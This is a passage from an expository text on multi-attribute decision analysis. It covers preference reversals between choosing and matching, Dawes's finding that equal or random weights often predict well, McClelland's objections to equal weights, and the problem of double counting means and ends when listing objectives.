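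Perhaps people had made poor matches. Someone who gives cash too little weight when filling in the number will later see the package with more cash as better. In the last experiment, Slovic tried to rule this out by skipping the matching. He asked 11 people who typed or relied on typists to choose between two typists, one faster and one neater, and told them to assume that the two advantages cancelled out exactly. Ten picked the neater typist. He then interviewed six more people and corrected them whenever they denied that the advantages were equal. Five picked the neater typist, and the sixth proposed tossing a coin.

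Slovic argued that people want a choice they can easily justify. It is easier to tell a colleague that "quality matters most" than to defend a rate of exchange between typing errors and minutes. He saw the same habit in industry, where more than 12,000 firms had adopted a programme called Zero Defects to make workers do every job right the first time. Many found that productivity fell and deadlines slipped, and a large share dropped it.

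This study doesn't by itself refute the weighted sum. Someone with fixed weights who finds two packages equal can break the tie any way they like, including by taking the one with more cash. To refute fixed weights, an experiment has to show people choosing an option that ranks lower by their own matches.

### Weights that depend on the response

Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic reported evidence in 1988 that preferences change with the task. They described two road safety programmes, X, which would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and Y, which would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people were asked to choose between the two, 67% chose X. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for X.

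In a weighted sum, X is better if the 70 lives it saves are worth more than the $43 million it adds to the cost, or about $614,000 per life. Two-thirds of the people who chose therefore valued a life at more than that, while 96% of those who filled in a number valued it at less. No single set of weights fits both groups, and letting weights vary from person to person doesn't explain the difference unless the groups happened to hold very different values.

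Tversky and his colleagues proposed that the weights depend on the response r that the question asks for:

V = w₁(r)v₁ + w₂(r)v₂

They expected the more important attribute to count for more when people choose than when they match. People can choose just by asking which option is better on the most important attribute, but matching requires them to fill in a number, which forces them to consider amounts. In later work on preference reversals, Slovic, Tversky and others also argued that an attribute counts for more when the answer is in the same units. That would explain why dollar prizes weigh so heavily when people set prices in dollars. When the prizes were meals or cinema passes instead of money, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

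The same reasoning applies without gambling. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time.

Their study also showed what causes reversals among bets. Suppose a person chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $9. The experimenters then offer a choice between each bet and $6 in cash. If the person takes the $6 over the $ bet, they had priced that bet too high. If they take the P bet over the $6, they had priced it too low. If they prefer the $ bet to the cash and the cash to the P bet, their choices are intransitive, because they had already chosen the P bet over the $ bet. Only 10% of the reversals involved intransitive choices, while nearly two-thirds came from pricing the $ bet too high. Preference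 reversals therefore give strong support to the view that choices and prices measure different things, but little to the view that people's choices are intransitive.

In *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals*, Schkade and Johnson (1989) used a computer to record what people looked at. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while those who did not reverse showed little difference. Changing the starting point of the response scale reduced reversals between prices and ratings of attractiveness, which is good evidence that starting points help cause these reversals.

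The weights may not be what changes. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found results that the 1988 model could not fit. On their account, people keep the same subjective values for chances and prizes but combine them differently, sometimes adding them when they rate a bet's attractiveness and multiplying them when they set a price. Suppose the chance and the prize of a P bet are worth 0.95 and 0.3 to someone, and those of a $ bet 0.5 and 0.7. Adding gives 1.25 for the P bet and 1.2 for the $ bet, while multiplying gives 0.285 and 0.35, so the order changes even though the values stay the same. If Mellers and colleagues are right, an analyst who knew which rule a person was using could in principle recover stable values.

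Weights can also shift with the information available. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974) had people compare two options, with information on one attribute given for both and on another attribute given for only one or the other. People gave extra weight to the shared attribute, even when warned against it. A letting agent who lists the rent of both flats, but the commute for only one and the size for only the other, may therefore lead tenants to give rent more weight.

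The gap between matching and choosing has held up in recent work. *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) reports two large studies with eight medical dilemmas. In one dilemma, about nine in ten participants treated female and male patients as equally valuable when filling in the number of patients, but more than 80% of them then chose to help the women. Errors in matching do affect such choices. People who had undervalued the project better on the more important attribute when matching were later somewhat more likely to choose it, with correlations of −0.34 and −0.20. But careless errors alone would not make so many people lean the same way in a choice between equal numbers of men and women.

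### Watching people choose

In all these experiments, researchers inferred how people think from the answers they gave. In the 1970s, psychologists began to record the steps that lead to an answer. They had reason to expect weighted sums to describe those steps poorly, because Roger Shepard had argued in 1964 that people can judge single attributes quite well but struggle to take proper account of several at once. In a passage that Slovic quotes, Shepard suggested that people escape from a hard choice by adopting "a special state of mind", whose weights clearly favour one option and last long enough for them to decide. For example, someone picturing a crowded train might sign the lease on flat C for its ten-minute commute, then be bothered by the rent for the rest of the year.

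In John Payne's 1976 study, participants chose among apartments. They were given a board of envelopes, each containing one fact about one apartment, and thought aloud while opening the ones they wanted. Payne varied the number of apartments, from two to twelve, and the number of attributes.

The envelopes a person opens help show how they are choosing. With ten flats and six attributes there are 60 facts, and a weighted sum needs all of them. A person who first checks the ten rents, keeps three flats and then reads the other five facts about each opens only 25 envelopes, and knows far more about some flats than others. A very uneven search like this shows that the person is not scoring every option on every attribute, though a uniform search does not prove that someone is adding up scores.

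When choosing between two apartments, Payne's participants searched in a way consistent with weighing advantages against disadvantages. With more apartments, they tried to eliminate some quickly after looking at only a few facts. According to Slovic and colleagues, several studies found the same sequence. People first compare many options on one attribute and reject those that fall short, much as in elimination by aspects or Simon's rule of separate aspiration levels. Once few options remain, they seem to weigh strengths against weaknesses. Time pressure, missing data and attributes that are hard to compare all encourage the simpler rules.

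An information board may encourage elimination, because opening envelopes takes effort. Edward Russo and Larry Rosen avoided this by displaying the options in full and tracking people's eyes as they chose. They combined the recordings with spoken reports. People tended to compare two options at a time and keep only the better one for the next comparison. Russo and Barbara Dosher found that some people ignored small differences, as Tversky's students had, and that others simply counted the attributes on which each option was better. These shortcuts sometimes led to worse choices. Among the three flats from the first section, C beats both A and B on commute and size, so it comes first by counting, although A has the highest weighted total.

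Eye movements and envelopes show what people look at, but not how much weight they give it. Researchers used spoken reports to learn this. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson attacked such reports in a paper that drew on six experiments, arguing that people are often unaware of what influences their judgements and that investigators who rely on introspection "would be better advised to remain in the armchair". Slovic and colleagues thought the criticism important but overstated, because researchers studying choice had often checked spoken reports against theoretical predictions or other data.

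Payne's evidence that participants eliminated apartments is stronger than any claim about how they weighed the last few, because what they said about eliminating an apartment can be checked against the record of their search. If a participant says "this one is too expensive" and opens no more envelopes for that apartment, the record confirms the report. A participant who says afterwards that rent counted twice as much as noise is offering a theory about their own weights, which may be wrong and which the record can't confirm.

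### Finding preferences or building them

By the 1990s many psychologists had concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. Slovic explains the idea with a baseball joke from Tversky and Richard Thaler. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says they are nothing until he calls them. The third umpire illustrates the constructive view, in which preferences often don't exist until people are asked for them.

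This view casts doubt on how analysts measure weights. They usually ask people to fill in numbers that make options equally attractive, and the road safety study suggests that people give the main attribute less weight when answering such questions than when choosing. A client might answer carefully and still get a recommendation they would never have chosen. More questions of the same kind would not reveal the problem, since the answers could be perfectly consistent with one another. The mathematician and psychologist David Krantz went further, suggesting that people may have nothing to maximise because many of their goals have no common measure.

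Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew the opposite conclusion from the same findings, and in 1993 they recommended multi-attribute utility theory as a way to construct values carefully. If people have no ready-made value for a wetland or for cleaner air, their answers to a survey that asks for one figure will depend on what the question suggests. In one experiment, 41% of participants chose better air quality over an upgraded computer but put a higher price on the computer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic compared designers of such surveys to architects who try "to build a defensible expression of value".

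Someone who helps to build preferences has more influence over the result than someone who only measures them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean warned that doctors who explain the options to a patient also help to form the patient's preferences. He thought they should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but had no simple rules for how. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews show the difficulty. Nine of the 11 students revised their answers, but the experimenter had pressed them harder the longer they resisted, so nobody can tell how many had found a view of their own.

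The case for a structured aid is strongest when the analyst asks in more than one way and shows the client any conflict. Suppose the person choosing a flat says that a commute 30 minutes shorter is worth $150 a month, or $5 a minute. When the analyst asks how many minutes would make up for $150, the person says 20, or $7.50 a minute. Each answer gives extra weight to the attribute it is expressed in, which is money in the first and time in the second. With space still worth $4 a square metre, flat A ranks first at any rate below about $7.67 a minute, so the person can take A without settling the conflict. If the second answer had been 15 minutes, or $10 a minute, flat C would rank first at that rate, and the person would have to decide which answer to trust.

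## 1974 to 1979: the defence that even crude weighted sums predict well

People who trade off rent against travel time differently depending on the question they are asked can still use a weighted sum if the final ranking hardly depends on the weights. In the 1970s, psychologists found that the weights often make little difference when the task is to predict something, such as a student's grades. Their evidence grew out of an older dispute over whether experts or formulas predict better.

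### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. Both were based on the same information, such as test scores, and predicted outcomes such as a patient's response to treatment. The statistical formula was often a weighted sum fitted by regression, which finds the weights that best predict known outcomes. Researchers had expected experienced clinicians to beat the formula, but Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that it predicted at least as well as the clinicians in all of the roughly 20 studies.

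The studies also left out things that clinicians may notice but nobody can easily code, such as their own reaction to a patient. So they show that clinicians are worse than a formula at combining coded information, but not that clinicians have nothing to add. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn reported a case in which experts supplied the information and then combined it badly. Doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of the features they had coded predicted survival.

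A weighted sum can also imitate an expert if the analyst fits the weights to the expert's predictions for many cases instead of to the outcomes. Such formulas match experts' judgements closely, even though the experts often say they use much more complicated rules. In 1960 Paul Hoffman warned that a close match does not show that the expert adds anything up. He called the formula a "paramorphic" representation, meaning that it reproduces the expert's answers without necessarily describing the expert's thinking.

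In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported a test of these imitations using the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had tried to tell from a personality questionnaire whether patients would be diagnosed as neurotic or psychotic. For 26 of the 29, a formula fitted to the psychologist's own judgements predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist had. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, argued in 1971 that this was because people get tired or distracted, while a formula applies their policy the same way every time. A year later he wrote that he had been wrong.

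### Weights chosen at random

Dawes had begun to wonder whether the expert's weights contributed anything. He asked a research assistant to build 10,000 weighted sums for each of several problems, with weights drawn at random. Human judgement determined only which factors were used and the direction of each one, so better college grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes reported in Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

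| Prediction | Judges | Weights fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
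| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The formulas fitted to the judges predicted better than the judges in every row. But random weights did about as well on average as the fitted weights, so the formulas' advantage had little to do with the judges' knowledge of how to weight the factors. Equal weights did better than either. Using equal weights amounts to averaging the random formulas, and when several predictors each correlate positively with the outcome, their average correlates with it better than the individual predictors typically do.

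In the three rows on students, equal weights even beat weights fitted to the outcomes. The Illinois study had ten factors and only 90 students, and weights fitted to such a small sample partly reflect its accidents. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with outcomes for the students used to fit them, but 0.57 for others. Dawes said that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per factor to do better than equal ones. The study of neurosis and psychosis had far more than that, with 861 patients and 11 factors, and its fitted weights explained about 21% of the variation in diagnoses, compared with 12% for equal weights.

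The evidence against the Oregon judges is weaker than it looks. The 0.19 is the correlation between an admissions committee's ratings and the faculty's later ratings, and it was calculated from only 23 of the 111 students because the committee had changed its scale. A correlation from so few people can easily be off by 0.2. The students had also all been good enough to be admitted, which makes any selection method look less accurate.

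A dean told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 was not much better than 0.2, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown that the rest could be predicted. He also heard a rejected applicant complain that it was unfair to turn her down on numbers alone, without an interview. He thought it less fair to put half an hour's conversation ahead of more than three years of grades when no evidence showed that interviewers chose better.

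### Why rough sums predict well

A sum works best when a higher score on each factor predicts a better outcome whatever the other scores are. This condition is much weaker than the ones a sum needs to represent preferences exactly. For example, the nine flats whose ranking no sum can reproduce still meet it. If their three sizes score 0, 5 and 13 points, from smallest to largest, and their three commutes score the same, from longest to shortest, the totals correlate 0.98 with the person's ranking, although they get some comparisons wrong.

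The same is true of the ellipses in the table. The experimenters gave each one a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are scores for size, eccentricity and greyness, so each score mattered only in combination with the others. A plain sum of the scores still correlated 0.97 with the values. But a sum can be badly wrong about a particular pair. Scores of 1, 1 and 7 and scores of 3, 3 and 3 both add up to 9, yet the formula gives the first ellipse 15 and the second 27. MacCrimmon's worry about accurate missiles with tiny warheads therefore matters little when predicting values across a wide range of missiles, but a good deal when choosing between two of them.

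Measurement error also helps weighted sums predict well. Random error in the outcome, such as careless grading, weakens every factor's correlation with it by the same proportion, so the best weights stay in the same ratio. Random error in the factors can make a compensatory rule the best one even when the true relationship is not compensatory. Suppose a student will pass a course only if their mathematics and writing are both above a certain level, and the department has only imperfect tests of each. An applicant who scores just above both limits may have a 55% chance of truly meeting each requirement, and so about a 30% chance of meeting both if the errors are independent. Another applicant, who scores far above one limit and just below the other, may have chances of 99% and 45%, and so about a 45% chance of meeting both. The second applicant is therefore more likely to pass.

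The factors in these studies also tend to go together, since students with high test scores usually have good grades. Let X and Y be two factors in standard units, each with a variance of 1, and let r be their correlation. One formula gives X twice the weight of Y, and the other does the reverse:

covariance of 2X + Y and X + 2Y = 4 + 5r

variance of each sum = 5 + 4r

correlation between the sums = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

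| Correlation between the factors | Correlation between the two sums |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

If the factors have a correlation of 0.5, the two formulas rank people in much the same way, so it hardly matters which one a department uses. The statistician Samuel Wilks pointed this out in 1938 for positively correlated factors. If the correlation is −0.8, one formula's total doesn't help predict the other's.

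### Small mistakes near the best choice

Dawes connected his results with a more general finding. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973), von Winterfeldt and Edwards argued that expected value usually changes little around its maximum, so a person can miss the best choice by a fair distance and lose little. They called this a flat maximum. The finding was unwelcome to experimenters, who pay people for accurate answers to encourage care.

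In one of their examples, a person has to say which of two objects is brighter. Suppose a right answer earns one cent and a wrong one nothing. The person answers "the first" whenever they think the probability that it is brighter exceeds a cutoff p. If all probabilities come up equally often, the expected earnings in cents are

½ + p − p²

The best cutoff is one half, which earns 0.75 cents per answer. A cutoff of one quarter or three quarters earns 0.6875 cents, about 8% less. The loss is small because the earnings curve is flat at its peak, so the loss grows with the square of the cutoff's distance from one half.

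The 8% loss looks larger when compared with what guessing would earn. Someone who tosses a coin without looking at the objects earns half a cent. Looking can add at most a quarter of a cent, and the poor cutoff loses a quarter of that gain. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recognised this and suggested measuring losses against the earnings from guessing.

The argument also depends on the options being close together. An investor who can put any sum into a fund and slightly misjudges the odds will invest slightly too much or too little. But a surgeon can only operate or not, and Slovic and colleagues cite work showing that a moderate error in a probability can lead to a significant loss in such choices. They also report that von Winterfeldt and Edwards later found that a badly built model can cause large losses by leading someone to choose a dominated option.

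### When only good flats are left

With equal weights, the three flats come out in the opposite order.

| Flat | Total with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 57 |
| C | 50 | 67 |

The correlation between the two sets of totals is −0.99. If a person's true weights are the first set, choosing C based on the second set loses them ten points, worth $100 a month.

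Suppose three more flats each cost $1,500, have a 60-minute commute and measure 30 square metres. They score zero on everything, so they come last under both sets of weights. This shared ranking of flats that nobody would rent raises the correlation between the totals to 0.96. However, equal weights still put C first, and the tenant still loses $100 a month.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, made this the main objection to equal weights in decision aids. Undominated options usually trade one attribute off against another, so their attributes tend to be negatively correlated. If there are only two attributes, the rankings on them must be exact opposites, but with more than two, some pairs can still be positively correlated. Among the three flats, commute and size correlate at 0.90, but rent correlates at −0.99 with commute and −0.94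 with size.

McClelland also argued that correlation is the wrong measure for a choice, and proposed dividing the true value of the chosen option by the true value of the best one. Equal weights can look better or worse on this measure than they do on correlation. In one of his examples, the undominated options lie along a quarter circle, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights explain only about 12% of the variation in the true totals, but they select an option worth 90% of the best. Reversing the true weights selects an option worth only 60% of the best.

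The order of the weights therefore matters more than their exact size. If the true weight is 0.25 in the same example, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 gives at least 95% of the best value. McClelland suggested ranking the attributes and using the ranks as weights. For the flats, this gives weights in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and A again comes first. McClelland also describes a study by J. Robert Newman that used the Automobile Club of Southern California's weights for 11 attributes of cars. Among 24 cars, the one that came first with equal weights was worth 59 points on the club's own scale, while the one that came first with rank weights was the club's best, worth 68.

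Both sides drew on a real decision about police bullets in Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted new handgun bullets that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents said these would cause terrible injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate 80 bullets on stopping power and injury, then weighted the ratings equally because the policymakers could not agree on any other weights. The city council accepted the bullet with the highest score, and Dawes presented this as a success for simple addition.

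The winner had more stopping power than the bullet then in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, so it was better whatever the weights. Weights were needed only to choose among the undominated bullets, where they made a large difference. McClelland calculated that three different bullets could come first, depending on the weight given to stopping power. The winner, chosen with equal weights, was a compromise that came first when that weight was between 0.33 and 0.54. For someone who gave stopping power a weight of 0.7, it was worth only 65% as much as the best bullet. Equal weights may have been a fair settlement between the two sides, but that is a political argument and does not rest on the studies of grades.

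### Predicting grades and knowing what someone wants

A department that predicts grades can eventually check its weights against the actual grades, but someone choosing a flat has no such outcome to use. If rent matters most to them, equal weights misrepresent their preferences rather than approximate them.

*An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights in Additive Utility Models* tested how well weights predict preferences. Seventy people gave weights by several methods, and the experimenters used each person's weights to predict that person's answers on twenty pairs of options. Most methods did about equally well, but equal weights were "clearly inferior". This supports McClelland. It also helps analysts a little, since they can choose whichever method their client finds easiest.

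Dawes wanted to use sums even for goals that nobody can measure, such as a graduate student's long-term professional fulfilment, and proposed adding up applicants' test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. Weighting these equally is partly a guess about what leads to success and partly a decision about what the department values. William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke objected that a correlation doesn't measure how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that a department with a fixed number of places only needs a good ranking. The reply is reasonable for a department that admits 20 of 200 applicants, since a few mistakes near the cutoff matter little, but it doesn't help a tenant who can rent only one flat.

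The success of crude sums also weakens the case that people think by computing weighted sums. Dawes called such sums "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit almost any data too easily. *The Experienced Utility of Expected Utility Approaches* applies the point to expected utility, which is also a weighted sum, and concludes that predicting people's decisions well proves very little about how they reach them. This is one reason psychologists began recording which envelopes of information people opened and how their eyes moved as they decided.

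An analyst cannot infer someone's values from a well-fitting formula either. *Interrogating the validity of cumulative indices of environmental and genetic risk* explains that with three or more factors, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well and only slightly worse than the best set, and some are very different from it. A formula that predicts a tenant's choices may therefore give rent a weight of 0.5 when 0.3 would have predicted them almost as well.

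### Equal weights or one good reason

Later researchers simplified further and asked whether a single factor might be enough. The best-known one-reason rule is take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person goes through yes-or-no clues, such as whether the city is a capital, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first clue on which the cities differ. The rule is the opposite extreme from equal weights. With three clues, it gives the same answers as a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1, because each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones.

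If the analyst knows every case in advance, no weighted sum can predict better than regression. But forecasters have to estimate the weights from a sample, and *Cognitive success* describes how this can let simpler rules predict better. It discusses work by Rieskamp and Dieckmann, in which weighted sums tended to do better when the clues carried separate information. When the clues largely repeated one another, take-the-best tended to do better than the sums if the sample was small and about as well if it was large. The pattern has exceptions.

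One good factor can also beat several with equal weights. If two factors in standard units have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other, their equally weighted sum has a correlation with the outcome of

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance, an interview has one of 0.1, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Adding the interview to the test with equal weight lowers the correlation with performance from 0.5 to 0.35. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* warns employers about this case. It also finds that equal weights often work almost as well as regression when the sample is no larger than about 200 and the best weights are similar. In a real example from bank lending, loan officers tried to pick out the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt, and averaged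 74% correct. Dawes points out that a single factor, the ratio of assets to liabilities, got 80% right.

Equal weights have nevertheless forecast well. *Psychological AI* describes a comparison on 20 forecasting tasks in which weights of +1 and −1 predicted new cases better on average than regression. The Bank of England later found that leverage ratios, which give all of a bank's assets equal weight, predicted bank failures more accurately than the standard risk-weighted models in international regulation.

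Forecasters need not go all the way to equal weights. *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting* recommends moving each fitted weight b part of the way towards the average weight:

new b = (1 − e)b + e × average b

The factors must be in standard units. The value of e runs from 0, which keeps the regression weights, to 1, which makes all the weights equal. The less a forecaster knows about the relative importance of the factors, the larger e should be.

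Someone choosing a flat is seldom ignorant in that way, because the weights are their own. If their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, taking the cheapest flat gives the right answer and equal weights give the wrong one. If their weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, equal weights correctly pick C, worth 80 points, while the cheapest flat is worth only 40. Neither shortcut is safe until the tenant has at least decided whether rent matters more than the other factors.

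## 1976 to 1992: causes and effects listed as separate factors

Carefully chosen weights still give the wrong answer if the list of factors includes the same concern twice. Suppose a tenant scores flats on rent, commute and size, then adds distance from the office. If distance matters only because it lengthens the commute, nearby flats now get credit twice for a short commute.

This is one of several complaints people have in mind when they say that a weighted sum loses causal structure. MacCrimmon objected in 1968 that a sum gives the wrong value to factors that are valuable mainly in combination, such as a missile's accuracy and yield. The law professor Laurence Tribe argued in 1974 that an analyst can't take people's goals as fixed, because they can change as people pursue them. The method's own defenders, including Keeney and Raiffa in their 1976 textbook, warned against counting a concern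 twice.

### Counting deaths twice

Suppose a council has to choose between speed cameras and warning signs for a dangerous road. It scores each plan from 0 to 100 on deaths avoided and on cost, where a higher cost score means a cheaper plan. It gives deaths avoided a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.4.

| Plan | Deaths avoided | Cost | Total | Total with speeding added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
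| Cameras | 80 | 40 | 64 | 68.6 |
| Signs | 60 | 75 | 66 | 64.3 |

The signs win by two points. A councillor then proposes adding a factor for less speeding. The council cares about speeding only because it kills people, and both plans save lives only by slowing the traffic, so each plan gets the same score for speeding as for deaths. If speeding has a weight of 0.4, the weights sum to 1.4, and once the council divides them all by 1.4, the cameras win by more than four points.

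Adding speeding as a separate factor has raised the effective weight of deaths from 0.6 to about 0.71. The cameras come first whenever that weight is above 0.64, so they now win, although nobody has learned anything new about the plans. Any weight above 0.1 for speeding would have changed the winner.

The council could instead share the original 0.6 between deaths and speeding, just as someone who splits a commute into two journeys should share its weight between them. The totals for these two plans would then be right. But the council would also give points to any plan that slowed traffic on an empty road where nobody was at risk, so it is safer to leave speeding out.

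In *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, Marttunen, Haag and colleagues find much the same requirements for a list of objectives in Keeney and Raiffa's book and later textbooks. The list should cover every important consequence, stay short, avoid double counting and partial overlap, and contain only objectives that people can understand and measure. If the analyst plans to add up scores, preferential independence must also hold.

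Keeney and Raiffa also suggested testing whether an objective belongs on the list by asking whether leaving it out could change the best course of action. As far as Marttunen and colleagues know, few analysts use this test, presumably because it is hard to do in one's head. The test also fails to detect double counting. Leaving out speeding changes the winner from cameras to signs, so speeding passes the test, but only because the council has counted deaths twice.

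Real lists are long enough that such duplicates can go unnoticed. Marttunen and colleagues went back to a study of wastewater systems near Zürich that had 19 objectives. One was few stomach infections from indirect contact with wastewater, measured by how often the sewers overflowed into rivers and lakes. Another was sufficient drainage capacity, measured by incidents such as overflowing manholes, and its description also mentioned that people could come into contact with the wastewater. Someone who gives drainage capacity a high weight partly because of infections counts infections twice, while someone thinking only of flooded streets does not. An analyst cannot tell from the data on the options which is happening, because the overlap lies in that person's reasons.

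Lists also grow because stakeholders add objectives they expect to favour their preferred option. An effective way to do this is to add a second version of an objective on which that option already does well.

Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking for objectives on which the options' scores rise and fall together. A strong positive correlation may mean that two objectives overlap, like the ecological quality of a lake and the quality of its water. One objective may also be a means to the other, as when less phosphorus in a lake leads to less overgrowth of algae. Or the two may share a cause, as when poor maintenance of sewer pipes leads to both polluted groundwater and broken pipes. In that case an analyst should normally keep both objectives, because polluted groundwater and broken pipes are separate harms. The correlation alone does not distinguish these cases, so the analyst needs to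 know how the factors affect one another before removing any.

### Asking why an objective matters

In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney separated fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which they want for their effects. To tell them apart, the analyst asks why each objective matters. If a councillor answers that less speeding matters because it saves lives, reducing speeding is a means objective. It belongs in an account of how the plans work and should not have its own weight.

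The councillor might also answer that fast traffic frightens children walking to school. Fear is a harm in its own right, so the council can add it to the list with a weight that covers only fear. If the plans score 80 and 60 on it and its weight is 0.05 before rescaling, the signs still have the higher total score.

Whether an objective is a means depends on the decision. In one of Keeney's examples, the US Environmental Protection Agency could manage carbon monoxide by trying to reduce emissions, the concentration in the air, people's exposure, or the harm to their health. The first three matter because they affect health, and an agency that aims at health has more tools than one that aims only at emissions. But an engineer designing an exhaust pipe controls only the emissions and may reasonably treat reducing them as a fundamental objective.

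Sometimes an analyst has to score a means because nobody can predict the end. A council with no estimate of deaths might score speeding instead. This counts deaths only once, but whoever sets the weight has to guess how many lives slower traffic will save, and a bad guess about crashes will then look like a low regard for life. Keeney and Gregory, in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say that a measure should be direct, as well as unambiguous, comprehensive, operational and understandable.

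### When every factor is necessary

Suppose a foundation is comparing three projects. It scores each on its chance of success and its benefit if it succeeds, then averages the two scores.

| Project | Chance of success | Benefit if it succeeds | Average of the two | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 10 | 50 | 9 |
| Middling | 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Long shot | 1% | 100 | 50.5 | 1 |

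The average puts the long shot first, although its expected benefit is the lowest of the three. Changing the weights doesn't help. If the chance of success has a weight of w and the benefit has the rest, the totals are

safe = 10 + 80w

middling = 50

long shot = 100 − 99w

The middling project is the best, but it beats the safe one only if w is below 0.5 and the long shot only if w is above about 0.505, so no weights put it first.

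The average is misleading because a project gets points for a large benefit even when it will almost certainly fail. Multiplying the chance of success by the benefit avoids this. The foundation could get the same ranking by adding the logarithms of the two numbers, as with the missiles, so the mistake is adding these particular scores.

Multiplication can give the wrong answer too. Suppose a project needs a permit, a loan and a builder, and each is 80% likely to come through. Multiplying gives a 51% chance of getting all three. But if the lender and the builder are both just waiting for the permit, all three succeed or fail together and the chance is 80%. If at most one of the three can fall through, the chance is 40%. The individual scores are the same in each case, so finding the right figure requires knowing how the steps are connected.

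### Predicting results and valuing them

A defender of multi-attribute utility theory can reply to these examples that a chance of success should not be an attribute at all, because the foundation does not value it alongside benefits. In Keeney's 1975 account, a probability distribution pⱼ(x) describes the possible consequences of each option j, where x lists the levels of all the attributes, and the utility function u applies only to those consequences. Keeney allowed the probabilities to come from mathematical models, simulations, data or personal judgement. In the council's case, pⱼ would include what engineers know about how cameras slow traffic and how slower traffic saves lives, while u would include the council's view of how much money a life is worth. Analysts could later use influence diagrams to draw the links behind pⱼ.

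Once facts and values are separated, "independent" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Two outcomes may be statistically dependent, because one causes the other or something else causes both. A person's preferences about one outcome may also depend on the level of the other. Neither kind of dependence implies the other. Polluted groundwater and broken pipes may tend to occur together, yet a resident may mind each just as much whether or not the other happens. Conversely, a diner may want red wine only with beef. If the restaurant chose the main course and the wine by separate coin tosses, the two would be statistically independent, but the diner's preference about the wine would still depend on the main course.

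As with Fishburn's two job offers, correlation between outcomes does not affect expected utility if utility is additive. If each of the resident's two harms has a 10% chance of happening and subtracts 10 points, the expected loss is 2 points whether or not the harms are correlated.

| Loss if both happen | Harms always occur together | Harms occur independently |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |
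| 30 points | 3.0 | 2.1 |

In the top row, the losses add up. The bottom row is for a resident who especially dreads losing both clean water and working drains, so it matters a good deal to this person whether the harms have a common cause. The analyst needs a joint probability for the two harms and a utility function with an interaction term, such as the multiplicative form.

The two kinds of dependence are connected when people score means rather than ends. Slower traffic saves many lives on an open road but few on a road with a barrier down the middle. A councillor who scores plans on barriers, speed and cost will therefore pay less for lower speeds when there is a barrier, so preferential independence fails. If the same councillor scores lives and cost instead, the problem may disappear, because the interaction was in how barriers and speed affect deaths. Keeney held in 1992 that a failure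 of independence generally means the analyst has overlooked a fundamental objective or has used a means as one. This explanation fits the road example well, but it fits the resident poorly, because the resident's dread of losing both services is a value and not a mistake about causes.

### Who decides what counts as a fact

Separating facts from values also lets different people handle each. Engineers can estimate how many deaths each plan will prevent, and elected councillors can decide how much to spend on preventing them. Denver used ballistics experts for the factual part when it chose its police bullets.

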